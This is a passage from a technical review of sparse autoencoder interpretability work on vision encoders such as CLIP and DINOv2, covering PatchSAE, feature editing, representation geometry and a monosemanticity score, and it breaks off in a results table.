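Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built PatchSAE, a dictionary for patch tokens, to find where in a picture each feature fires (*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, ICLR 2025).

PatchSAE is trained on the residual stream after layer 11 of 12 in CLIP's ViT-B/16, which cuts each image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The training setup is close to Fry's, with a ReLU, an L1 penalty, ghost gradients, ImageNet images and an expansion factor of 64, which gives 49,152 features. The main change is that Lim and colleagues trained on all 197 tokens of each image (the 196 patches plus the CLS token). On average, 149 features are active on a token, about six times as many as in a dictionary they trained on the CLS token alone.

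### From patches to images and classes

Lim and colleagues show where a feature fires by multiplying each image patch by the feature's activation there. Patches where the feature is off turn black and the others stay visible, which roughly outlines the concept. The outline can't be finer than one 16 × 16 pixel patch.

They also need summaries for whole images and classes. If $h_{ij}(s)$ is the activation of feature s on token j of image i, the summaries are

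$$a_i(s)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{ij}(s)>\tau\big),\qquad a_c(s)=\sum_{i\in c}a_i(s).$$

The first sum counts the tokens of image i on which the feature exceeds a threshold τ = 0.2. The second adds these counts over all images of class c. If a feature exceeds 0.2 on 30 patches of one hen picture and on 12 of another, its score for the two pictures together is 42. The score measures area more than strength, so a feature that fires weakly across a whole lawn scores higher than one that fires strongly on a bird's eye.

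To find out what a feature means, they collect reference images, the pictures with the highest average activation of that feature over all patches. They then check how many ImageNet classes these pictures come from. If $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on class c, the label entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

The entropy of a feature's class labels is zero when all its reference images belong to one class and about 1.39 when four classes share the activation equally. A feature for dogs and a feature for the colour blue can both have high entropy, because each covers many classes. To tell them apart, Lim and colleagues also compute the standard deviation of the class labels, which follow a hierarchy of related words. The standard deviation is lower for the dog feature because dog breeds are close together in the hierarchy, while blue things are scattered across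 it.

### Shapes, colours, objects and printed words

Most PatchSAE features fall into two large groups. Features in the first group fire rarely and weakly, and many have no recognisable meaning, much like the cluster Fry found. Features in the second group fire often and strongly, and more of them have a recognisable meaning. Among these, low-entropy features usually respond to something specific, such as a single class, and high-entropy features usually respond to a style that the images share.

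Some interpretable features respond to a colour, such as yellow or blue, and others to an object with a particular colouring, such as dogs with black, white and brown coats. There are features for hens, nets and Christmas, and one that responds to the printed word "MILK". Others respond both to a word and to a picture of the thing it names, such as teeth or cupcakes. This is plausible for an encoder trained to match pictures to text, since a caption often repeats the words in the image.

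In two pictures of hens, the hen feature fires on the bird in both. The strongest features that fire in only one picture correspond to its setting or style, such as "yellow" or "net".

The kind of concept a feature responds to also depends on the layer. Lim and colleagues trained more dictionaries at layers 2, 5 and 8 and looked at one patch in a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the patch's three strongest features represent the bridge. At layers 5 and 8 they respond to a triangular shape, and at layer 2 they fire mainly on the chosen patch and are hard to interpret. This is only one picture, but the result fits Fry's expectation that late layers hold more abstract features.

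### What changes when CLIP adapts to a new task

Lim and colleagues checked that the features matter for CLIP's predictions. When they replaced the activations at layer 11 with PatchSAE's reconstruction, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every feature set to zero, it fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the features with the highest scores for a class reduced accuracy sharply, while switching off a similar number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

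Accuracy also rose with the number of top features kept when the rest were switched off. This is weaker evidence, because the procedure seems to give each picture the feature list of its true class, which would reveal part of the answer.

The main experiment concerns MaPLe, a method for adapting CLIP to a new dataset with a few labelled examples. MaPLe adds a small number of learned tokens to the input and the first few layers of both encoders. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the same dictionary can be used on the image encoder before and after adaptation. The experiment tests two explanations for the higher accuracy. The new tokens might activate features that distinguish the new classes and were previously off, or the right features might already have been active but not linked to the right class names.

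Lim and colleagues compared the most active features of each class before and after adaptation on 11 datasets, using versions of MaPLe trained on half of the classes. The table shows six of the datasets. Its last two columns give the normalised average number of features per class that were highly active both before and after adaptation, or only after it.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Active both times | Newly active |
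|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.12 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.00 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.07 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points with practically no new features. In nine of the 11 datasets, at most 0.24 features per class were newly active, while 10 or 11 were active both before and after. The other two datasets had more new features, which make up about one in six of the highly active features on DTD and more than a third on EuroSAT. The new EuroSAT features are specific to particular classes, while general features for aerial images were active both before and after.

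Lim and colleagues conclude that most of MaPLe's accuracy gain over plain CLIP comes from linking existing features to classes in a new way. They based this on counts of features, though, and did not measure what share of the gain the new links account for. MaPLe was also more accurate when they kept the same number of features in both models, which supports their conclusion. In examples from Flowers102, the top two features of a class were highly active in both models, but only MaPLe classified the flower correctly.

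The dictionary may bias the result somewhat. It was trained on plain CLIP, so a direction that matters only after adaptation might end up in the reconstruction error and never count as a new feature. Lim and colleagues repeated the switching-off experiment with a dictionary trained on MaPLe and got consistent results. But they did this on ImageNet, where adaptation gained less than four points and there was little change to detect.

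MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which moves the class vectors that CLIP compares with the image, so new links between features and classes could come partly from this change. Results on the half of the classes that MaPLe did not train on fit this reading. Accuracy on them rose only slightly on seven datasets and fell on four, including a drop from 62.4% to 55.8% on EuroSAT. A real improvement in what the image encoder detects would probably carry over better.

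### Concepts that CLIP unites and DINOv2 does not

PatchSAE covers only CLIP, so it can't show which features come from training on captions. Stevens and colleagues, who published the saev library, compared CLIP with DINOv2. For each encoder, they trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on 100 million layer-11 patch activations from ImageNet images.

One CLIP feature responds to accidents, including photographs of car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of collisions, which have few colours or shapes in common. The closest feature in the DINOv2 dictionary did not fire reliably on the same pictures, and its top images did not show crashes in general. DINOv2 has features for parts of the scene, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but Stevens and colleagues found none that covered accidents across styles.

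They found a similar difference for countries. One CLIP feature fires on symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not on a portrait of Louis XIV of France. Another fires on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not on the Belgian flag, which has the same colours as the German flag. They found no comparable features in DINOv2.

Their explanation is that captions group pictures that look different. People write "crash" under both photographs and cartoons of crashes, so training CLIP on captions encourages it to represent both with a common direction. DINOv2 is trained without captions. This explanation is plausible and could help account for why systems that combine the two encoders sometimes do better than systems with one.

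However, the evidence consists of a few examples, and Stevens and colleagues chose the training settings by inspecting the resulting features. Failing to find an accident feature in one DINOv2 dictionary is weaker evidence than finding one in CLIP, because the concept might be divided among several features or appear in another dictionary. The comparison would be more convincing if it counted the features in each model that have no match in the other, and if it used larger dictionaries, such as the 32,000-feature one for DINOv2.

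### Editing a feature on chosen patches

Stevens and colleagues also tested their interpretations by changing features and observing how the output changed. In the first test, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final CLS token to recognise 200 bird species, with 79.9% accuracy. Their interface lets a user select patches in a picture, see which features are strongest there, and raise or lower them. The edit happens at layer 11, so CLIP's last layer can still carry it into the CLS token that the classifier reads.

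| Bird in the picture | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

In each case, the new species resembles the old one except for the removed feature. A gray kingbird, for example, looks like a tropical kingbird with a gray chest.

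The second test used DINOv2 and semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of an image. Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the patch tokens. It scored 35.1 out of 100 on the ADE20K dataset in mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted area of each class overlaps with the true one. This is well below the best systems but good enough for testing edits.

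Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature on every patch, including those where it should not matter. Without the sand feature, the classifier labelled a beach "earth, ground" and "water", and the rest of the picture hardly changed. Without the bed feature, it labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table". Suppressing a car feature removed the cars and also a van. Because the other labels hardly changed, Stevens and colleagues argue that the features are nearly independent in practice, even though their directions aren't exactly perpendicular.

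Such edits are better evidence than a gallery of images because they can fail. If the "blue feathers" feature had responded to branches or sky, lowering it would probably not have changed the prediction to a similar bird without the blue. But the 79.9% and the 35.1 measure the classifiers before any edit. Stevens and colleagues present the edits as qualitative examples and acknowledge that finding suitable features still takes manual exploration. So we don't know how often an edit does what its label predicts. An image on the border between two similar species might also change class after almost any edit. Edits of the same size to unrelated features would help rule that out.

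### Features for a region and features for the whole image

A feature whose top images all show dogs could respond to the whole animal or just to fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) therefore examine a feature's information scope, meaning how much of the image the feature depends on.

Large vision transformers are known to produce a few patch tokens, often in plain background areas, with very long vectors. Earlier research found that these outlier tokens lose the details of their own patch and carry information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues built on this work and noticed that the outliers move to other patches when the picture shifts slightly, whereas a token that describes a dog's ear stays on the ear.

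One measurement compares each feature's activations on the same patches in two crops of an image. For a ViT-B/16, the image is enlarged to 15 × 15 patches, and two overlapping crops of 14 × 14 patches are taken, one from the top left corner and one from the bottom right. The crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches and a strip of their surroundings differ. Each feature's activations on the shared patches are recorded in both crops, and each of the two maps is scaled to sum to one.

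They then compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps. If one thinks of the maps as piles of earth, this is the least work that turns one into the other, counting the amount moved times the distance. The score averages the distance over the feature's five strongest images and divides by the diagonal of the shared area:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt2}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big).$$

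CDS stands for Contextual Dependency Score. Here p is the number of patches along one side, which is 14, and $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the two maps of feature j for image m. If all the activation is on the same patch in both maps, the distance is 0. If it moves three columns and four rows, the distance is 5, and dividing by 13√2 gives 0.27.

Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries on the last layer of three CLIP encoders. Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher scores, so they set a threshold between the two for each encoder (0.14 for ViT-B/16) and treated features below it as local and those above it as global. Global features make up 29% of the dictionary for ViT-B/16, 15% for ViT-L/14 and 32% for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger, 336-pixel images. In the first two encoders, global features are much more active than local ones on outlier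 tokens and much less active on ordinary tokens.

To see what each group contributes, they subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on the result. The tasks were ImageNet classification, ADE20K segmentation and depth estimation on indoor photographs, which was scored by error.

| Encoder | Removed group | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
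|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | global | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | none | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | global | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | local | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | none | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| | global | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the local features. Removing them cuts the score by 38% to 55%, while removing the global ones changes it by less than a point. Depth estimation follows the same pattern, although its classifier also received the unedited CLS token, which may have replaced some of the missing global information. For classification, removing the local features lowers the score by ten points on the smallest encoder but raises it by two on the 336-pixel one, so global features may be more useful in larger models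 or at higher resolution. DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images, also lost much of their segmentation score without the local features.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the local group contains most of the dictionary. Removing an equally large random group would show how much of the damage comes from size alone. The term "information scope" is also too broad for the score, which measures only whether a feature stays in place when its surroundings change a little. A feature that fires on a ball only when the rest of the picture shows a tennis court would stay on the ball in both crops and count as local, although it depends on the whole scene.

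### What top-activating images can mislead about

The tennis ball illustrates a general problem with SAE features, which Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. By a late layer, attention has mixed information from the whole image into every patch token, so the patch where a feature is strongest may only co-occur with whatever made the feature fire. A PatchSAE map shows where a feature is active, but the cause may lie elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues propose tracing an activation back to the patches that produced it with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed.

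Top images are also a tiny and unusual sample of a feature's activity. An average of 149 of PatchSAE's 49,152 features are active on each token, so the average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain about 250 million tokens, which gives roughly 760,000 activations per feature. The ten strongest images show little about the weaker activations, which may be responses to something else. Lim and colleagues rank images by a feature's average activation over all patches, which also favours images in which the concept fills the frame, so a feature for dogs' noses would show mostly close-ups.

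Every feature has top images in every dataset, even if the dataset doesn't contain its concept. Lim and colleagues examined a feature for hockey and skating in several datasets. Its top images among food photographs included one with a hockey game in the background and one with a game character on roller skates. Its top images among flowers and pets had no clear connection to skating, and only the low average activation showed that the concept was missing. Without the activation value, a reader could easily invent a meaning for these images.

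A gallery of top images can't reveal feature absorption, because a dog feature that misses dalmatians would still show only dogs. Stevens and colleagues' car feature has the opposite problem. The label "car" was too narrow, since the van disappeared along with the cars.

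## The 32,000-feature dictionary of DINOv2

Word vectors can't help to name the features of DINOv2. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a dictionary of 32,000 features and looked at which of them are used for other tasks, such as recognising an object or estimating depth. Their study of the features' geometry raises doubts about the linear representation hypothesis.

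### Training and ranking the features

The encoder is DINOv2 Base with four registers, and its tokens have 768 dimensions. Registers are extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model room to store information about the whole image. Each image has 261 tokens, counting 256 patches, the CLS token and the four registers.

The SAE uses BatchTopK and keeps eight features active per token on average. It explains more than 88% of the variance, while the TopK dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues for CLIP explain 68% to 83% with 64 features per token. The encoders differ, though, and Fel and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which tends to give a high R².

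Their dictionary also has an unusual constraint. Every feature direction must be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable across training runs. To make this practical, they grouped the activations from 1.4 million images into 128,000 clusters and computed the dictionary as

$$D = SC,$$

where the rows of C are the cluster centres, and each row of S holds non-negative weights that add up to one.

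To measure how much a task uses a feature, they trained a linear classifier (or, for depth, a linear predictor) on DINOv2's activations. Such a model has one weight vector $w_c$ for each output c. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction splits the output into one contribution per feature, and the average contribution of feature j is

$$\mathrm{mean}(z_j)\cdot\langle d_j, w_c\rangle,$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction. For example, a feature with an average activation of 0.2 and an inner product of 3 with the "rabbit" weights adds 0.6 to the rabbit score. One that is ten times as active but has an inner product of 0.1 adds only 0.2. The score ignores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which the classifier may also use.

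Classification uses a much larger part of the dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation, possibly because an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs. Within each task, the 100 most important features point in more similar directions than 100 random ones and span fewer dimensions.

### What each task uses

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fires almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. Unlike ordinary background features, they turn off when the animal is missing from the picture.

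To confirm this, they covered random parts of each image, using 8,000 masked versions per explanation, and measured how the feature's activation changed. The animal affected the activation most, although the feature fires outside it. A map of the feature's activations would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the grass around the rabbit. This is an extreme case of the problem Han and colleagues described for late layers.

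The classifier can use such a feature because its input includes the average of all patch tokens along with the CLS token. Evidence for a rabbit therefore counts wherever it appears in the image, and some may remain when part of the animal is hidden.

Fel and colleagues interpret the feature as a learned negation, active on patches that are not the rabbit in images that contain one. Feature absorption could be a simpler explanation. Attention may spread the information that there is a rabbit to all tokens, while more specific features for ears or fur replace the general rabbit feature on the rabbit itself. The masking test would give the same result under either explanation.

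For segmentation, the 50 most important features all fire along the edges of objects, such as animal ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Their directions also lie close together in the dictionary. Features for sand or beds can affect segmentation too, as Stevens and colleagues showed by suppressing them. But the ranking covers the whole task, so it may favour border features, which help with many classes, over a sand feature that helps with only one or two.

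Depth estimation from a single image depends on monocular cues, which are the hints about distance that one eye is enough to see. To find out which cues the features respond to, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important depth features reacted. They found three groups:

- Features for perspective, such as converging lines, react to warping the image and to a filter that keeps only fine detail.
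- Features for shadows and gradual changes in light react mainly to median filtering, which smooths away shadows.
- Features for changes in texture, such as a shift from sharp to blurred areas, react to both blurring and median filtering.

Many features respond to more than one kind of cue. The choice of alterations also limits which groups can appear, so the dictionary may contain other kinds of depth features. DINOv2 represents these cues even though its training involves no depth measurements.

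Hundreds of features fire exclusively on register tokens, while only one fires exclusively on the CLS token. The register features respond to properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur, artistic style and lens distortion.

### Where the geometry departs from superposition

In the superposition picture, features are rarely active and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Three DINOv2 features are instead active across the whole dataset, and they indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A linear classifier can read a token's exact position from its activation up to about layer 8. After that, only a coarser signal remains, and in the last layers it occupies about two dimensions, like a pair of coordinates.

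To test the second rule, Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with random directions and with directions spread as far apart as possible. By the lower bound from the first section, the largest overlap among 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions can't be below 0.036. Their best arrangement, which took six hours to compute on a GPU, reached 0.066. The trained dictionary moved away from this ideal. Most pairs overlap only slightly, but a noticeable share of features form tight clusters, and others form nearly opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts.

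The opposite pairs are compatible with superposition. Elhage and colleagues' toy network also stored features in opposite pairs, and an SAE needs two features for the two ends of an axis because its activations can't be negative. The clusters are harder to reconcile with superposition, but the SAE may have caused some of them. Fel and colleagues point out that training on squared error puts more features where the activations vary most. Their requirement that features be weighted averages of real activations could add to the clustering, because such averages can't spread out as freely as arbitrary directions.

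How often two features fire together is only weakly related to how close they are in direction. The correlation is 0.28, so one explains about 8% of the variation in the other.

Fel and colleagues also looked at DINOv2's activations without a dictionary. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the tokens of a single image. A few components captured most of the variation, and the tokens formed a connected set, with gradual transitions that followed the outlines of objects. In five pictures of snow leopards, the leopards' tokens also fell in similar places.

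Position can't explain this pattern, because position information corresponds only to about the third to fifth components and the pattern remains after that information is removed. However, smoothness is a weaker objection to the linear picture, because neighbouring patches look alike and feature strengths can change gradually between them.

### Tokens as sums of points from several regions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In their account, a concept is a point, which they call an archetype, rather than a direction. Archetypes come in groups, and each group defines a convex region made up of all the weighted averages of its archetypes. A token is the sum of one point from each active region:

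$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in T_i} z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j\in T_i} z_{ij}=1.$$

$S$ is the small set of active groups, $T_i$ lists the archetypes in group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is the weight of archetype $a_{ij}$. The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all sums of a point from one region and a point from the other.

In two dimensions, suppose the animal group has the archetypes cat at (0, 0) and rabbit at (4, 0), and the colour group has white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 2). Each group's region is then a line segment, and their Minkowski sum is a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high. A token that is three quarters rabbit, one quarter cat and halfway between white and brown lies at (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1).

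In the linear picture, "rabbit" would be the direction to the right, and you could always add more of it. Adding 5 in that direction moves this token to (8, 1), far outside the rectangle, where the model has no tokens. If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, steering should work until the token reaches the rabbit edge and then stop working or do damage. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often fails at high strengths.

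In the same example, the rectangle is also the sum of a horizontal segment of length 1, another of length 3 and the vertical segment. This gives the same set of activations with three groups instead of two. Anyone trying to recover the concepts can't tell from one layer's activations which version is right, so Fel and colleagues recommend also using attention weights and earlier layers.

Part of the argument for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so the sum lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. But the model computes the values from each image's tokens, so the corners of the hulls change from image to image, while the hypothesis needs archetypes that stay the same. The argument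 also does not cover the MLP outputs in the residual stream.

Three experiments on ImageNet support the hypothesis, though none of them is decisive:

- A straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the area where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The second result is unsurprising, since that path runs from one real token to the next.
- Ten archetypes per image reconstruct its tokens with a lower error than the SAE. But the archetypes come from that same image, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images.
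- The archetypes fall into clusters that tend to be active together, as one would expect if they come in groups. Other kinds of structure could produce such clusters too.

Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one and explicitly avoid saying that their results contradict it.

### What each type of SAE assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of SAE works well only for concepts with a particular geometry. So if concepts differ in geometry, the choice of SAE matters more than you would expect from its reconstruction error.

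| SAE type | Where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | within a range of angles | those that differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a stored point | those that lie far enough apart |

For example, suppose three concepts lie along one line, near 1, 3 and 6. A ReLU feature fires either on everything above some threshold or on everything below it, so one that fires on the middle concept also fires on one of the other two.

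Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept it covers, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Both ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate.

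A second test used five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. A K that suits the simplest cluster is therefore far too small for the most complex one.

They designed SpaDE to avoid both problems. It compares the input x with a set of stored points $W_i$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x-W_i\|_2^2\big).$$

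Sparsemax turns these values into non-negative activations that sum to one, most of them zero. λ controls how quickly activation falls with distance. The output is thus close to a single-group version of the Minkowski picture. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters.

On DINOv2, they trained SAEs with 200 features on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 1,500 images each. SpaDE had the best class detectors, with a perfect F1 score for four classes, including the gas pump and the French horn. But these ten classes look very different from one another, and 200 features are fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activations, so the test is weak evidence about large dictionaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance on a language model. They required more than 85% for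 their main analysis and kept SpaDE only as a comparison.

### Concepts in a hierarchy

Ordinary SAEs may also handle hierarchical concepts poorly, such as animals, dogs and dog breeds. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that models represent a general concept and its subtypes in perpendicular directions, while the directions for subtypes of the same concept can overlap. They call this conditional orthogonality. It is looser than the linear representation hypothesis, under which all directions should be nearly perpendicular.

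When the directions for subtypes overlap, an encoder that computes all features at once can activate a subtype that isn't present. Suppose the directions for poodle and terrier have an inner product of 0.5, and a token contains only poodle, at strength 1. An encoder that uses the decoder's directions gives 1 for poodle and 0.5 for terrier. Matching pursuit subtracts the poodle part first, which leaves nothing, so terrier stays at zero.

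Costa and colleagues built this procedure into an SAE called MP-SAE. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the next feature tends to describe something new. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so MP-SAE can also detect features that any single linear projection of the input would miss.

On artificial data with a known concept tree, MP-SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels, while the existing SAEs, including Matryoshka, did not. Costa and colleagues also report that MP-SAE finds features in CLIP and DINOv2 that ordinary SAE encoders miss, some of them shared between images and text. The artificial test gives clearer evidence because the correct answer is known. Users can also add steps after training without making the reconstruction worse.

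### Concepts that form curved surfaces

Some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a circle, years in a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation along one of these shapes gradually changed the model's output, so the shapes affect what the model does.

An SAE can represent a circle in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of features spans the whole plane. Four are enough, one for each half of two perpendicular axes, with at most two active at a time. In tiling, many features each cover a small arc. Twelve evenly spaced directions, with only the nearest one active, would explain at least 93% of any point's squared length with an L0 of 1. That is a good result by the usual measures, but you couldn't tell from any one of the twelve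 features that there is a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues trained and compared five types of SAE on Llama, with 64, 128 or 256 active features per token. The SAEs showed dilution, in which many overlapping features each cover part of a shape. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

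In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, TopK dictionaries came closest to capture at about K = 4 and did worse with fewer or more active features. Most of the CLIP dictionaries described earlier have many active features per token, which could favour dilution. But the experiments on capture and dilution used a language model and artificial data, so we don't know whether the same happens in image encoders. DINOv2's position features may come closer to capture, since three of them describe something roughly two-dimensional.

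Bhalla and colleagues looked for the features that belong to one shape by fitting a statistical model to which features are on or off together. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, but comparing the features' directions did not. Features of one shape can point in quite different directions, so the interactive map of DINOv2 features, which places similar directions close together, may separate them.

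### Useful without being true

Bhalla and colleagues themselves point out that one can defend SAEs without claiming that the linear picture is correct. An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads one curved concept over many features. Its value then depends on whether people can use the features. Fel and colleagues found the Elsewhere features and the three kinds of depth cue with an ordinary sparse dictionary, even though they came to doubt the theory behind it. The edits by Stevens and colleagues changed predictions as expected, but did not show that a bird's colour is a single direction.

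Good reconstruction alone is a weak defence, though, because the dictionary from the first section that only restates the neurons also preserves the geometry perfectly and is useless. Usefulness also depends on the task. A feature that covers one part of a curved concept can detect that part well, but removing the whole concept requires finding all the other features that share it. Raising a single feature may also push the activation away from the curve instead of along it.

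## A score for whether a feature has one meaning

A dictionary with 65,000 features is too large to check by eye, and a gallery of top images covers only the features someone chose to show. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues propose the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. They also suggest using it to choose features for steering LLaVA.

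### How the score works

The score needs a large set of test images and a second image encoder, the judging encoder, to compare them. Pach and colleagues mostly use DINOv2 for this, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. If E(x) is the judging encoder's vector for image x, the similarity of images n and m is the cosine

$$s_{nm}=\frac{E(x_n)\cdot E(x_m)}{|E(x_n)|\,|E(x_m)|}.$$

Next, they record the feature's activation $a_n$ on every image and rescale these numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

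$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-\min a}{\max a-\min a}.$$

Each pair of images gets the weight $r_{nm}=\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$, which is large only if the feature responds strongly to both. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}}.$$

This way, nobody has to decide how many top images to look at, and weak activations count too, though less than strong ones.

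For example, suppose two of four test images show koalas, and the similarity is 0.9 for those two images and 0.1 for every other pair. The table gives the rescaled activations of two features.

| | Koala 1 | Koala 2 | Rug | Truck | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Feature B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 |

For feature A, only the koala pair has a weight above zero, so the score is that pair's similarity. Feature B also fires on the rug, so it has three weights: 0.8 for the koala pair, and 0.9 and 0.72 for the pairs that match the rug with one of the koalas. The weights add up to 2.42 and the weighted similarities add up to 0.88, so the score is 0.88 / 2.42, or 0.36.

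An early preprint of the paper gave a different formula, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. On the four images, that formula would give 0.12 for feature A and 0.15 for feature B, so feature B would score higher even though it mixes koalas and rugs. The preprint's results can't have come from this formula, because they include scores of 1.00 for some features, and a sparse feature could never get close to that. The final version gives the formula above, which is the one to implement.

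If a feature fires on fewer than two test images, all its weights are zero and the score is undefined. If it fires on exactly two, the score is the similarity of that pair. This matters for very wide dictionaries, where many features rarely fire.

### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids, one for each of two units, which could be SAE features or CLIP's own neurons. Each grid held the 16 images that most activated its unit. Participants chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority choice counted.

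The raters chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases, and did so more often when the two scores were further apart. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than chance, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The preprint's appendix reports 71% for gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 and 85% for gaps of 0.4 to 0.5.

The 82.8% agreement holds if all score gaps up to 0.9 are equally common, and the questions were selected to cover them about equally. Two features drawn at random from one dictionary usually have closer scores. In the dictionaries with an expansion factor of 4, last-layer scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, so most random pairs probably differ by less than 0.3. For such pairs, the score would agree with people perhaps two times out of three. The score separates clean features from messy ones well, but it can't reliably rank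 features of similar quality.

The raters also saw only the top 16 images for each unit, while the score uses activations on the whole test set, so the study didn't test whether people would find the weaker activations coherent. Still, Pach and colleagues made it easy to test competing scores by compiling the 1,000 pairs, the raters' choices and the units' activations on all 50,000 test images into a benchmark.

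### The best feature and the typical one

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS token of CLIP ViT-L/14 at four layers and on its final output vector. They used BatchTopK with K = 20, with and without the Matryoshka scheme, and expansion factors from 1 to 64. Their main table lists the highest score in each dictionary. The table here adds the average for the Matryoshka dictionaries only.

| Layer | Best neuron | Best, ×1 | Average, ×1 | Best, ×4 | Average, ×4 | Best, ×64 | Average, ×64 |
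|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
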